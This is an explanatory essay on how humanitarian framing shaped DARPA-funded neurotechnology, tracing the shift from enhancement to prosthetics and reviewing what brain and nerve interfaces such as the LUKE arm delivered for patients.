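# How humanitarian aims in defense-funded neurotechnology affect dual-use AI risk

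## What is meant by humanitarian framing in defense neurotechnology?

In 2012 Jan Scheuermann, an American woman paralyzed from the neck down, used electrodes implanted in her brain to control a robot arm and feed herself chocolate. UPMC, the University of Pittsburgh's medical center, whose neurosurgeon placed the electrodes, announced this in a press release about restoring ability to people who cannot move their arms. Scheuermann later used the same implant to fly a simulated F-35 fighter jet. Arati Prabhakar, then director of the Pentagon agency that helped pay for the work, described the flight at a conference called Future of War, as McGarry reported in *This Woman Flew an F-35 Simulator with Her Mind* (2015).

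Both experiments belong to neurotechnology, the techniques that record or alter the activity of the nervous system. Neurotechnology is still used mainly in medicine, but military agencies have funded research on it since the 1970s and have often described that research by what it would do for wounded soldiers and paralyzed patients. Humanitarian framing is the practice of presenting research mainly by its benefit to patients, victims or the wounded, whether or not that benefit is its only aim. The term does not imply dishonesty, since officials can sincerely present a program this way and still want other things from it. The dispute is over whether the framing has changed how closely anyone looked at military uses of the results, and whether research on artificial intelligence (AI) funded for helpful purposes runs the same risk.

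### DARPA and its program managers

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the US military. The government founded it in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, and its stated mission is "to create and prevent technological surprise". Its budget for fiscal year 2026 is $4.322 billion. DARPA pays universities, companies and institutes to do most of the research.

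Program managers decide what that research will be. According to DARPA's *Program Managers*, these scientists and engineers conceive an effort, define its milestones and oversee the teams, and they typically serve less than five years. DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?* offers recruits an initial term of two years and "unparalleled freedom". In Codon's *DARPA Neurotechnology* (2023), Niko McCarty and Milan Cvitkovic counted at least 40 neurotechnology programs in 24 years, most of them led by just eight managers.

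One person's account of a program's purpose can therefore matter a lot, and that person may leave before anyone decides what else to do with the results. Others stay and are promoted, such as Geoffrey Ling, an Army doctor who started DARPA's large effort on brain-controlled prosthetic limbs and was directing the agency's biological technologies office by 2015.

### The parts of a brain-computer interface

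A brain-computer interface (BCI) lets its user operate a machine with brain activity (Government Accountability Office, *Brain-Computer Interfaces*, 2022). *Optical Noninvasive Brain–Computer Interface Development* (Scholl, Bar-Kochba and colleagues, 2021) divides such a system into three parts, which record neural activity, process the signal, and perform the task.

Scheuermann's system shows how these parts fit together. Two electrode grids, each a quarter of an inch square with 96 contact points, recorded the firing of individual neurons in the region of her brain that would normally move her right arm and hand. A decoder, the algorithm that turns recorded brain activity into commands, identified the firing patterns that went with particular observed or imagined movements, such as raising the arm or turning the wrist. Within three months she controlled the device, a robot arm from the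 Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), in seven dimensions: three for the position of the hand, three for the angle of the wrist and one for the grip. Some newer interfaces also stimulate the brain so that the user feels what the hand touches.

A command to turn or tilt can control any machine that accepts it, so an aircraft simulator could take the place of an arm. Engineers can also keep the task and change the neural recording.

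Recording methods differ mainly in whether they need surgery. Implanted electrodes sit among the neurons and give the clearest signal, but the operation carries risk and the implants have a limited life. *Brain-Machine Interfaces*, a 2016 article by McLoughlin and his APL colleague Emelia Probasco, puts that life at several years. The best-known non-surgical method, the electroencephalogram (EEG), reads electrical activity through the scalp. It is quick and portable, but it shows only roughly where in the brain the activity arose. Other non-surgical methods track the flow of oxygenated blood to active neurons. That flow peaks three to five seconds after the neurons fire, which is too slow for steering anything fast.

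This difference is decisive for military planners. Scholl and colleagues, who also work at APL, call penetrating implants "fundamentally incompatible" with use in the able-bodied soldier. But they see "tremendous value" in patients whose brains researchers can reach directly, because a function that works through an implant is a proof of concept for attempting it without one. On this view, work on patients' implants can help develop headsets for soldiers who would not receive implants themselves.

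### Restoring and enhancing

Restorative technology is meant to return a function lost to injury or illness, while enhancement is meant to raise a healthy person's abilities above their normal level. In *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation*, Moreno, Gross and colleagues (2022) take this distinction from a 2003 report by the President's Council on Bioethics, a US advisory body. They recommend it only as a rule of thumb, because it is hard to apply to some cases, such as sleep loss.

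Moreno and colleagues describe a headset, made by Halo Neuroscience, that passes a weak electric current through the scalp. Navy SEALs reportedly tested it at five sites, and it improved their performance, for instance by offsetting the effects of lost sleep. A SEAL who has been awake for two nights performs below his own normal level, so a device that only brings him back to that level does not fit the definition of enhancement. It does not fit the definition of restoration either, because he is not ill or injured. He is tired because of his orders, and the ordinary remedy is sleep. Moreno and colleagues count the case as enhancement, but a medical officer could truthfully describe the same headset as a treatment for fatigue.

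The neurosurgeon Munyon (2018) gives a harder example in *Neuroethics of Non-primary Brain Computer Interface*. An interface that restores patients with post-traumatic stress disorder might also help healthy soldiers control their reactions to stress in battle. The two uses are easy to tell apart, but one device could serve both, so Munyon wants reviewers to ask how hard a technology would be to repurpose. He also adds a "disruptive" category for interfaces that override a person's autonomy, as in interrogation.

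### Dual use, and where AI comes in

"Dual use" commonly describes either a technology with both civilian and military purposes or anything that can both help and harm. These meanings differ because a military use can be helpful, such as a prosthetic arm for a wounded sergeant, and a civilian employer could abuse a brain monitor. Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025), in *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, call neurotechnology "inherently" dual use. They also judge that its military application is at a very early stage, with much of the research confined to laboratories in a few countries.

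An application that looks military may still serve a humanitarian aim. In the 2025 study *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control*, a man with a spinal cord injury used decoded finger movements to steer a virtual quadcopter through obstacle courses. Flying a quadcopter was his own top priority for restored ability. A change of purpose occurs only when methods, data or devices funded for one stated aim are used for another, and enabling a paralyzed man to fly for pleasure is still within the aim of helping paralyzed people.

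The decoder is a form of AI, today usually machine learning, and in some programs it has been the main product. Researchers in a DARPA program on memory used an off-the-shelf machine to record and stimulate the brain, and McCarty and Cvitkovic describe the algorithms as the chief advance. Algorithms are also easier to transfer between settings than surgery is. Andrew Schwartz, the senior scientist on Scheuermann's study, said the methods his team had used in monkeys also worked for her. McLoughlin proposes a second role for AI in a future system for military command and control, in which a person would choose an action by brain signal and AI would carry out the detailed steps.

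The other point of entry is AI research unrelated to the brain, which defense ministries and civilian funders also support for helpful purposes. *AI Principles* (2019), by the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, lists health care and humanitarian programs among the uses of military AI and gives predicting kidney disease in veterans as an example. Dual-use AI risk is the chance that AI methods, data or systems funded for a helpful aim add to military or coercive power without anyone reviewing the change. This definition excludes cases where a government openly decides, after review, to build a weapon from medical research, though people may still oppose that decision.

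### Three claims that need different evidence

Critics of defense-funded neurotechnology often make three claims in one breath:

- Claim A: military aims existed beside the humanitarian ones.
- Claim B: results passed from the humanitarian work to the military work.
- Claim C: the humanitarian framing caused weaker scrutiny.

Claim A is trivially true in one sense, since every DARPA program has to serve national security and care of the wounded is itself a military aim. DARPA's public list of its "game-changing military capabilities" includes nerve implants for soldiers who have lost limbs, alongside stealth and precision weapons. The claim is interesting only if it refers to aims beyond care, such as better performance by healthy soldiers or control of weapons. Evidence for it has to date from the time of the funding, such as budget requests, calls for proposals and statements by the managers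 in charge. Later remarks are weaker evidence. For example, when Prabhakar said in 2015 that "we've also opened this door", she could have been describing a plan or a discovery made along the way.

Supporting Claim B requires identifying the decoder, dataset, device or finding that moved and showing where it went. A shared funder or a similarity between two programs is not enough, because both could draw on the same published science. *Flight simulation using a Brain-Computer Interface* (Kryger, Wester and colleagues, 2017) provides an unusually direct link, since it reports that signals and decoding developed for a robot arm can control other systems. But the study involved one patient and a simulator, and the paper names recreation for disabled people as a benefit. It documents reuse of the method but does not establish whether any military system benefited.

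Claim C is causal and by far the hardest to establish. It requires a comparison, such as one between similar projects that had different stated purposes and faced different questions from reviewers, or minutes in which a reviewer waived a question because the work was for patients. Weak scrutiny of a program with a humanitarian framing is not enough. If ethics boards never ask about later military use for any project, the framing could not have caused the gap.

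Claims about scrutiny also have to specify the kind, because a board that protects research subjects may carefully examine the safety of an operation without ever conducting an end-use review, which examines what the results will be used for. Thin public scrutiny can also have more mundane explanations. McCarty and Cvitkovic found DARPA's neurotechnology programs laborious to trace, and when they asked why the agency's website was so incomplete, they were told that staff were too busy to curate it.

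*The Military Is Funding Ethicists* (Scoles, 2021) reports two remarks, one by Moreno and one by his co-author Nicholas Evans, that show how easily the claims can be confused. Evans saw "no obvious therapeutic reason" for a patient to learn to fly a fighter jet by BCI, and suggested that there might be a strategic one. That is an inference about aims, so it bears on claim A. Moreno said that DARPA's pride in civilian benefits "helps with Congress and with the public", which is a judgment about how useful the framing is. A reader who combines these remarks may come to believe claim C, though neither man described a reviewer who looked less closely.

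### How a framing could matter

Humanitarian framing could help a program win money, recruit researchers and patients, have its work placed in a lenient review category, or quiet public objection. Only the last two would reduce scrutiny directly. Money and recruits would enlarge the program, which may then produce more work that others can reuse.

Congress is the obvious place to look for an effect of humanitarian framing on funding, since DARPA acknowledges that it could not do its work without broad support there. In April 2023 the agency held a Demo Day in a Senate office building, where a Brown University engineer showed a spinal implant meant to restore movement after injury, according to the Carney Institute for Brain Science's *Carney scientists present their groundbreaking spinal implant research to Congress* (2023). Legislators therefore saw restorative work, but it is unknown whether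 this changed any votes.

The effect of humanitarian framing on recruitment is better documented. Scheuermann volunteered after she watched a video of another paralyzed patient, Tim Hemmes, reach out with a robot arm to touch his girlfriend. She was paralyzed by a degenerative disease and was not a veteran, but she told CBS that the Department of Defense was paying for some of the work "for vets" and that it was an honor to be of service to them. A medical purpose also gives researchers access to patients they could not recruit with money alone. Defense Media Network's *Taking Neurotechnology into New Territory* recounts that DARPA-funded teams studying mood recruited people with epilepsy or Parkinson's disease who already had electrodes in their brains for treatment. Many of these patients also had anxiety or depression, so they had something to gain from the research. Scientists have a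 reason to take part too. Munyon observes that research funds are increasingly hard to obtain and that the Department of Defense can be an important source, and a restorative project lets researchers take that money while remaining within medicine.

The effect on review would support claim C most strongly. Munyon's scheme, which assigns each category a different acceptable balance of risk and benefit, shows how this effect could work. He thinks continuing a restorative project that addresses an important clinical problem is likely to be justifiable unless the potential for misuse is "particularly egregious". An augmentative project with more than minimal risk requires "intensive ethical examination". Under rules like these, whoever chooses a project's label also determines how strictly it is reviewed, and the example of the sleepless SEAL shows that more than one label is sometimes possible.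 However, Munyon's scheme was a proposal, and he wanted extra scrutiny for all defense-funded projects, whatever their category.

Public objection is the hardest of the four to observe because an objection that nobody raises leaves no record. Moreno thought that civilian benefits help because the work then "isn't just about 'supersoldiers'". This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, though surveys on enhancement can test part of it. Civilian benefits could have this effect without anyone deceiving the public. People who read that a paralyzed woman can feed herself may approve of that real benefit without ever having heard about the aircraft.

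## Did DARPA fund enhancement before it spoke of healing?

DARPA did fund brain interfaces for enhancement before it spoke of healing. When it asked Congress in February 2002 to fund a program called Brain Machine Interface, it said the purpose was to augment human performance and did not mention patients. Two years later it was promising that injured veterans would benefit first, and by 2005 it was looking for teams to build a prosthetic arm. The reason the agency changed its wording is much harder to establish. The best-known explanation, that officials wanted to escape bad publicity about mind-controlled weapons, is partly a journalist's inference.

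### From 1974 to the soldier without limits

DARPA first funded brain-computer interfaces in 1974, in a program called Close-Coupled Man/Machine Systems. Its researchers studied whether signals read through the scalp could carry commands to a machine or reveal that an operator was tired. Biology remained a minor interest of the agency until the 1990s, when biological weapons became a threat to US security. This account comes from a 2018 Atlantic article by the journalist Michael Joseph Gross (not the Gross who co-wrote with Moreno), which also appeared in Defense One as *The Pentagon's Push to Program Soldiers' Brains*.

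In 1997 DARPA created Controlled Biological Systems, a broad effort to connect living and nonliving systems, which the zoologist Alan Rudolph managed. He told Gross that he had worked on using the brain's movement signals to control "a prosthetic leg or an arm, a robot, a smart home", or on sending the signals to another person. If he remembered correctly, artificial limbs were among the intended uses from the start. But he said this roughly 20 years later, after brain-controlled arms had brought DARPA a lot of good publicity.

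Michael Goldblatt, who came to DARPA in 1999 from a job as science and technology officer at McDonald's, made enhancement a priority. He predicted that soldiers with "no physical, physiological, or cognitive limitation" would be key to survival and dominance in future wars. Brain-Machine Interface was one program in his portfolio, and most of the others were for able-bodied troops. Augmented Cognition used readings of brain activity to adapt a soldier's equipment. *Neuroscience, Ethics, and National Security* (Tennison and Moreno, 2012) describes a version in which a cockpit would send information through whichever of the pilot's senses was least busy. *DARPA on Your Mind*, an earlier article by the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno (2004), describes two more of the programs. Continuous Assisted Performance sought to keep soldiers awake and effective for up to seven days, and Metabolic Dominance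 sought a food supplement that would vastly improve their endurance.

DARPA advertised these aims. In *Enhancing Human Performance*, a speech at the agency's 2002 conference, DARPA manager Joe Bielitzki asked how to turn the average soldier into an Olympic-level endurance athlete on demand. He expected to measure success by whether the International Olympic Committee banned the method. Much of the speech was about medicine, including dried blood platelets for remote battlefields and ways for wounded soldiers to control their own bleeding and pain. One aim of that self-treatment was to let the wounded keep fighting. Bielitzki described a single goal for healing and enhancement, the soldier's "ability to survive and fight".

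Goldblatt told Joel Garreau, whose book chapter *Be All You Can Be* covers DARPA's work on linking brains to machines, that his inspiration was his daughter, who used a wheelchair. So the people behind the budget papers may have been interested in healing, even though the papers used the language of enhancement.

### How the wording changed between 2002 and 2005

In the 2002 request, DARPA described Brain Machine Interface as a way of "augmenting human performance through the ability to access neural codes in the brain". It wanted to connect those codes to outside devices, find ways to read them without surgery, and learn whether the same methods could detect an intention to deceive. In its *FY 2004/2005 RDT&E Program* (2003), DARPA dropped the work on deception but kept the aim of augmenting performance. It planned to spend $12 million, $17 million and $20 million on the program over three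 fiscal years. It wanted to decode movements ranging from reaching and grasping to kicking and digging, and the device could be a robotic limb or some other system. DARPA did not mention in either description that such research could help amputees.

DARPA's next request, *FY 2005 RDT&E Program* (2004), lists Brain Machine Interface under a new name, Human Assisted Neural Devices. At about the same time, DARPA published an overview of its strategy that asked readers to imagine troops using "the power of their thoughts to do things at great distances". Almost the same sentence had appeared in its strategic plan of February 2003, where, according to Moreno, it ended the discussion. In the overview, it is followed by another paragraph, in which DARPA promises that "the immediate benefit will be to injured veterans", who would control artificial limbs in a natural way. DARPA had apparently added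 the benefit to veterans while keeping the military use.

DARPA's *Revolutionizing Prosthetics* (2005), the call for proposals that named Geoffrey Ling as program manager, dropped the military use. It asked for an arm that would "restore full motor and sensory capability to upper extremity amputee patients". Patients had to be able to wear the arm for 18 hours a day without discomfort, and the winning team had to complete an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for human trials. These are requirements for a medical product, so DARPA had changed what it was buying as well as how it described it. The first two contracts were worth $18.1 million and $30.4 million (Pope, 2016, *DARPA Prosthetics Programs Seek Natural Upper Limb*), together about what the agency had planned in 2003 to spend on Brain Machine Interface over three years.

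Ling told Pope that the new prosthetics program "builds on" Human Assisted Neural Devices, whose researchers had decoded the brain's movement signals well enough to drive a robotic arm. In *Defense Research Sciences* (2005), a budget request, DARPA told Congress that the project containing its brain interface research also supported the prosthetics effort, and that better access to neural signals might one day improve training and the analysis of intelligence images. The first well-documented transfer therefore went from a program about performance to a program for patients, the reverse of what critics usually worry about.

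### Did bad publicity cause the change?

Gross thinks so. He writes that when "the prospect of mind-controlled weapons became a public-relations liability", officials recast the purpose of their neurotechnology research as healing injury and curing illness.

DARPA did attract bad publicity after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when it announced a surveillance program called Total Information Awareness, with an all-seeing eye as its logo. Congress objected strongly, and the program's head, John Poindexter, resigned in 2003. According to Gross, the scandal also drew unwanted attention to research on super-soldiers and on joining minds to machines. Moreno recounts that an outcry over civil liberties then ended LifeLog, a planned database of everything a person wrote, saw and heard.

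Rudolph himself had raised the possibility of soldiers controlling a jet by thought, so hostile reporters had not invented the idea of mind-controlled weapons. He did so in an interview with the science writer John Horgan, who recalled it in Scientific American in 2013. Government Executive's *Defense research agency seeks to create supersoldiers* (November 2003) asked readers to imagine pilots flying fighter aircraft from the ground with their thoughts, though it said such advances were decades away.

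DARPA also had money at stake. In February 2003 it planned to spend $87.9 million in fiscal year 2004 on the project that contained its brain interface work. A year later it put that figure at $43.9 million and blamed a fall in the wider research budget partly on congressional cuts to biological programs.

Research on healthy soldiers provides better evidence for Gross's view, because the need to treat amputees cannot explain a change of language there. Between 2003 and 2005, DARPA repeatedly stopped describing work as enhancing soldiers and began describing it as maintaining them. The first two rows below compare the 2003 strategic plan, as Moreno quotes it, with the 2004 overview. The third compares the budget requests of 2003 and 2005.

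| Subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Heading for research on soldiers' abilities | "Enhanced Human Performance" | "Maintaining Human Combat Performance" |
| Goal for the individual soldier | "stronger, more alert, more endurant" | "as strong, alert, and endurant as he or she was before deploying" |
| Purpose of molecular interventions | "to enhance and improve human performance" | "to maintain human performance in the battlefield" |

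The sleep research continued under the new heading. As with the sleepless SEAL, DARPA could truthfully describe the same work either way, and the later wording brought it closer to medicine. Three changes in the same direction within two years are unlikely to be an accident, but we can't tell from them who chose the words or whether that person was worried about newspapers, Congress or something else. Congress seems at least as likely a concern as the newspapers. In the same 2004 request, DARPA redescribed a program that had been largely about computing with DNA as a way to help field commanders predict biological threats. It seems to have been trying to show lawmakers that its biology met an immediate military need, and helping wounded veterans was another such need.

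Other parts of Gross's account are weaker. He doesn't name an official who decided to recast the research or quote a document recording the decision. He also implies that Rudolph lost his position because the research made people nervous, but ordinary rotation would explain his departure just as well, since DARPA rotates its program managers every few years and Rudolph had been managing programs since 1997.

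Gross's statement that officials claimed the work "wasn't about weaponry or warfare" fits how DARPA presented the prosthetic arm, but it goes too far because the agency kept advertising other neurotechnology as military. Three weeks before the prosthetics call, the same office sought proposals for Neurotechnology for Intelligence Analysts in DARPA's *Defense Sciences Research and Technology* (2005). It was also funding Peak Soldier Performance, which aimed to keep soldiers functioning for three to five days with no sleep and almost no food. Moreno described that program in Center for American Progress' *The Role of Brain Research in National Defense*, an article about his 2006 book, and noted that much of his information was on the public record.

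### Other reasons to build an arm

The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan are an obvious reason for the change. By the time DARPA awarded the prosthetics contracts, two Army hospitals had treated more than 200 amputees from those wars, and Pope calls this the stimulus for the program. The timing also fits. The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, a month after the last budget request to use the old program name, Brain Machine Interface, and DARPA's description mentioned injured veterans within about a year. But amputations cannot explain why the agency also stopped mentioning enhancement in its research on sleep and endurance.

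Ling's own experience is a second reason. He specialized in neurological intensive care and was preparing to deploy to Afghanistan when DARPA interviewed him in 2002. Gross places his recruitment in the "time of crisis" around Total Information Awareness, but the interview took place the year before Poindexter resigned. One need Ling had in mind was a lighter way to carry medicines into combat, such as strips that dissolve in the mouth. There is little sign that DARPA hired him to make brain research look medical.

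Ling did not see himself as breaking with the earlier programs either. He credited Rudolph in particular with teaching him that hands are the brain's tools, and he told Gross that he had asked himself how to "liberate mankind from the limitations of the body". Goldblatt could have said the same about soldiers. Ling seems to have wanted both to overcome the body's limits and to help amputees.

A promise to build a brain-controlled arm for patients within four years would have been hard to take seriously before the results of the late 1990s and early 2000s. Researchers showed in the late 1990s that rats could move a simple device with brain signals, and monkeys controlled a robotic arm soon afterwards. In 2003, as Moreno describes, a team from Duke University reported the same principle in people who were awake during brain surgery. *Direct Brain-Machine Interface*, a DARPA presentation from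 April 2004 (Eisenstadt, 2004), listed a monkey that reached for and grasped food through a robot arm. It also listed human control of gripping force, though only in an "open loop", meaning that the person received no feedback from the device. Better prostheses for amputees were listed under future activities.

Once the work was ready for human trials, DARPA had to begin with people who had a medical reason to take part, whether its officials cared only about amputees or only about fighter jets. Rudolph had told Horgan that putting electrodes into healthy people was "not something we're going to do any time soon". A medical program is therefore poor evidence for either motive.

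The prosthetic arm can be explained without a publicity crisis. It had become technically plausible, wounded soldiers needed it, and a DARPA manager wanted to build it. The retreat from the word "enhancement" does look like a response to criticism or to the budget cuts, but that inference rests on timing and wording, without testimony from anyone who took part in the decision.

### The BRAIN Initiative in 2013

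By 2013 healing was the public reason for DARPA's part in a national brain research program. That year President Barack Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative, a federal effort to develop new tools for studying the brain, with $110 million for its first year. DARPA was to provide $50 million, the National Institutes of Health $40 million and the National Science Foundation $20 million, according to Scientific American. The largest share, 45%, was therefore to come from a military agency. The White House said DARPA hoped to improve the diagnosis and treatment of soldiers with post-traumatic stress, brain injury and memory loss.

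Horgan concluded that the Pentagon had become "much cagier about its motives" in the ten years since Rudolph talked to him about thought-controlled jets. But he was comparing an interview with one unusually frank manager to a White House announcement, which would usually be more guarded. The treatments were only part of DARPA's interest in the brain. Tennison and Moreno put the agency's funding for cognitive neuroscience research in fiscal year 2011 at about $240 million, nearly five times its pledge to the initiative. One of its projects at the time was a pair of binoculars that would alert soldiers to dangers their brains had registered without their noticing. Tennison and Moreno thought the project continued the spirit of Augmented Cognition, though DARPA seemed to have dropped that name.

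## What did the restorative programs achieve for patients?

DARPA had been funding work on better artificial arms for about seven years when President Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative, and it went on to fund research on touch, memory and mood. Patients have so far gained one prosthetic arm that they can buy, at least in principle, and a set of brain and nerve implants that worked for small numbers of research volunteers but have not become ordinary treatment.

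### The LUKE arm

CBS News' *Following the breakthroughs in prosthetics* puts the cost of Revolutionizing Prosthetics at $100 million. The project started in 2006 with two teams. According to Neurotech Reports, the plan was for DEKA, inventor Dean Kamen's New Hampshire company, to deliver a working arm with a neural interface by the end of 2007, while APL had four years to build a more advanced one. Tucker, in *The Cyborg Medicine of Tomorrow Is Inside the Veteran of Today*, recounts that Kamen first told Ling he was crazy. Ling replied that a couple of hundred young people had lost an arm and a couple of dozen had lost two, and Kamen lay awake that night wondering how anyone rolls over in bed without arms.

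The Luke arm that DEKA eventually produced needs no neural interface. Users control it mainly by tilting their feet, which motion sensors on top of their shoes detect, and can add switches or electrodes that pick up muscle activity. The hand has six preset grips. Someone who has lost the whole arm steers the hand up, down, left, right, forward or back, and software works out how to bend the shoulder and elbow. The FDA authorized the arm in May 2014 after reviewing data on 36 participants in a study funded by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), according to DARPA's *From Idea to Market in Eight Years* (2014).

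The best evidence on whether the arm helps comes from a later VA study, in which amputees trained with it in a laboratory and then used it at home for up to 12 weeks. In *Perceptions of satisfaction, usability and desirability of the DEKA Arm*, Resnik, Borgia and Acluche (2017) asked the 16 people who finished the home trial and already used a prosthesis to compare it with the DEKA arm. Fourteen preferred the DEKA arm's overall function, but 14 preferred the weight of their own prosthesis and 13 preferred its looks. DARPA describes the DEKA arm as similar in weight to a natural limb, but it hangs from a harness, and 11 of all 18 people who finished the trial called it heavy or very heavy.

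Resnik, Borgia and colleagues (2018), in *How do the outcomes of the DEKA Arm compare to conventional prostheses?*, compared how well people in the same study functioned with the DEKA Arm and with their own prostheses. After laboratory training, they performed everyday activities about as well with the DEKA Arm, but more slowly. Fifteen prosthesis users in this analysis went on to use the arm at home, and afterward they performed the activities better than with their own devices and just as fast. They also used the arm for more activities and felt less disabled, but their dexterity, pain, quality of life and community participation did not measurably change.

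These gains are real, but they come from the people most likely to show them. Staff let participants take the arm home only if they had at least fair control of it, and 57% of those who began the study did not finish. About two-thirds of those who withdrew gave at least one reason related to the arm. Among the 18 who finished, the number who definitely wanted such an arm fell from 16 after training to 12 after living with it, though a change that small could be due to chance.

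Few people went on to receive one of the prosthetic arms. DARPA delivered the first production arms to Walter Reed, a military hospital, in December 2016 (DARPA, 2016). The first two veterans received theirs in June 2017, by which time more than 100 amputees had taken part in studies, according to DARPA's *Giving the Gift of Independence on Fourth of July* (2017). Both men had been in the clinical trials, and the VA provided their arms, as Crotti (2017) reported. One of them, Fred Downs, had run the VA health system's prosthetics service, so he was not a typical patient. Jay Burkholder, the head of the manufacturer, Mobius Bionics, said dozens of arms could go on sale that year, depending on orders. In November 2018 Haidar, a London prosthetist writing with the law firm Kennedys, wrote that the arm had fewer than ten users worldwide.

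Price is one likely reason. Haidar put it at £200,000, with a warranty of only two years. The New Republic's *How Disabled People Get Exploited to Build the Technology of War* gives $250,000, while *Design and intelligent control of a low-cost, sEMG-driven, 3D-printed robotic hand prosthesis* gives about $100,000. The arm comes in three versions for different levels of amputation, which may explain part of the difference. International Business Times reported that DARPA acknowledged most private insurers seemed unpersuaded about covering such advanced prosthetics.

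Most veterans with arm amputations still rely on older technology. Resnik, Ekerholm and colleagues (2019) interviewed 808 of them for *A national study of Veterans with major upper limb amputation* and found that most prosthesis users had body-powered devices. Their average age was 63, so many had probably settled on a device long before the LUKE arm existed. Mobius still seems to support the arm, since the US device register, AccessGUDID, lists a battery cable for it as in commercial distribution (*Luke Replaceable Part*). That listing is poor evidence of how many arms are being bought.

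### Moving an arm from the brain

DARPA continued to pursue neural control. In 2009 it awarded APL another $34.5 million, and APL produced the Modular Prosthetic Limb, the arm that Jan Scheuermann used. DARPA now describes this limb as primarily a research tool. Amputees have tried it too. *DARPA's mind-controlled robotic arm does everything* (Lopez, 2016) describes Johnny Matheny, who had lost his arm to cancer and sometimes wore the limb as part of the research. It attached to a metal rod in his bone, and he controlled it with the muscles and nerves that remained above the amputation. Matheny said it could lift 45 pounds.

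Scheuermann's results show how much a brain implant could restore and how far it was from home use. Collinger, Wodlinger and colleagues (2013), in *High-performance neuroprosthetic control by an individual with tetraplegia*, describe 13 weeks of training. Their decoder assumed that the firing rate of each neuron, or small cluster of neurons, depends on how fast the hand is moving in each of the seven dimensions:

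f = b₀ + b₁v₁ + b₂v₂ + … + b₇v₇

Here f is the firing rate, each v is the hand's speed in one dimension, and each b is a number estimated for that neuron. To estimate the b values, the researchers recorded Scheuermann's brain activity for about six minutes while she watched the arm move by itself. She then took control while the computer blocked any movement that was not directly toward or away from the target, and the researchers used the new recordings to build the final decoder. The decoder could then use the equation in reverse to work out her intended movement from the firing of many neurons. The researchers repeated this calibration every day.

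In the last two weeks, Scheuermann succeeded in 91.6% of trials without computer assistance, compared with about 6% expected by chance. On nine tasks from a standard test of arm function, such as gripping blocks and tubes, she scored 15 to 17 out of 27. The researchers gave full marks only for tasks completed within five seconds, and her fastest took more than seven. In scored sessions, she never fully managed to pour from one glass to another and set the glass down.

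This was a large gain for someone who could not move her arms at all, but she had it only in the laboratory. The robotic arm sat on a stand beside her, cables ran from her head to the equipment, and preparation took about 45 minutes a day.

Researchers next tried to restore touch for Nathan Copeland, who had been paralyzed since a car accident in 2004. Surgeons placed two electrode grids in the part of his brain that controls movement and two in the part that receives feeling from the fingers and palm. When researchers touched a finger of the robot arm, its sensors detected the pressure and the implant stimulated the matching part of his brain. DARPA (2016) reported that he identified the right finger with nearly 100% accuracy while blindfolded. When the team pressed two fingers at once without telling him, he noticed and jokingly asked whether someone was playing a trick on him.

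DARPA's announcement said Copeland felt as if the researchers were touching his own hand. He was more measured when he told a Washington Post reporter, in a quote carried by Defense Media Network, "Sometimes it feels electrical, and sometimes it's pressure". So he could tell where he was being touched, but the sensation did not always feel like touch.

Years of stimulation might also have damaged the brain, but later research is reassuring. According to Cumberlink, scientists at Pittsburgh and the University of Chicago delivered 168 million pulses to five volunteers without a serious adverse event. The volunteers had their implants for a combined 27 years, an average of more than five years each. Five people are too few to rule out an uncommon harm.

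### Touch through the nerves of the arm

Amputees can regain touch without brain surgery because the nerves that once served the missing hand still connect to the brain. DARPA's Hand Proprioception and Touch Interfaces program (HAPTIX) implanted electrodes that read movement signals from those nerves and send sensation back through them. This approach cannot help someone like Copeland, whose injury interrupts the path between the nerves and the brain.

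At the University of Utah, a volunteer named Doug, who had lost his left hand about 25 years earlier, used such an interface to reach for a door in a virtual world. He pulled back in surprise when he felt it, then ran his fingers down the wood grain. DARPA planned to begin take-home trials of a complete prosthesis by 2019, but the Utah team did not get the FDA's permission for one until 2020. Until then, all the team's human studies with the implant had taken place in the laboratory, according to Neurotech Reports' *A Helping Hand*. Those studies used the LUKE arm, the one arm DARPA had brought to market for patients.

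Researchers elsewhere got nerve-connected limbs into people's homes, but only for a few volunteers at a time. *Home Use of a Neural-connected Sensory Prosthesis* describes the first two people to use one at home on their own. Their prosthetic hand could only open and close, but they could feel its thumb and two of its fingers. They also used the same hand without sensation before and after, so that the researchers could separate the benefit of touch from the benefit of the hand itself. In *Long-Term Home-Use of Sensory-Motor-Integrated Bidirectional Bionic Prosthetic Arms*, two people lived with touch-enabled arms for at least nine months, while a third used an arm without sensation for comparison. A 2025 study of a leg prosthesis with sensation, *Impact of Long-Term Home and Community Use*, had one participant.

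### Memory and mood

When Restoring Active Memory (RAM) began, DARPA wanted a prototype within four years that could show restored memories after 14 days, Tucker reports. DARPA promised up to $22.5 million to the University of Pennsylvania and up to $15 million to the University of California, Los Angeles.

The Pennsylvania team, under the psychologist Michael Kahana, worked with 25 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. While the patients studied lists of words, a classifier monitored their brain activity for patterns that usually came before forgetting. When it detected one, the system stimulated the side of the brain near the temple. The team reported in 2018 that this raised the chance of recalling a word by about 15% in relative terms.

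Researchers at Wake Forest and the University of Southern California, led by Robert Hampson, recorded the firing pattern in a patient's hippocampus, a region essential for new memories, when the patient remembered a picture correctly. They then stimulated the hippocampus with a version of that pattern. Also in 2018, they reported memory improvements of 35% to 37% in a small group of epilepsy patients. These patients were doing a different task, so the larger figure does not mean that this method worked better.

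Both results are scientifically impressive, since earlier attempts to improve memory by stimulation had often failed or made it worse, but they are far from what DARPA asked for. The tests covered minutes to a little over an hour instead of two weeks, and the participants were epilepsy patients in hospital, not soldiers with brain injuries.

DARPA planned to spend about $70 million over five years on its mood program, Systems-Based Neurotechnology for Emerging Therapies (SUBNETS). The program was meant to treat conditions such as depression and post-traumatic stress with closed-loop stimulation, in which an implant responds to the patient's brain activity instead of running constantly. Its main teams were at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Massachusetts General Hospital. In 2018 UCSF researchers reported stimulating a brain area just above the eyes in 25 epilepsy patients.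 Those with moderate to severe symptoms of depression felt better almost at once.

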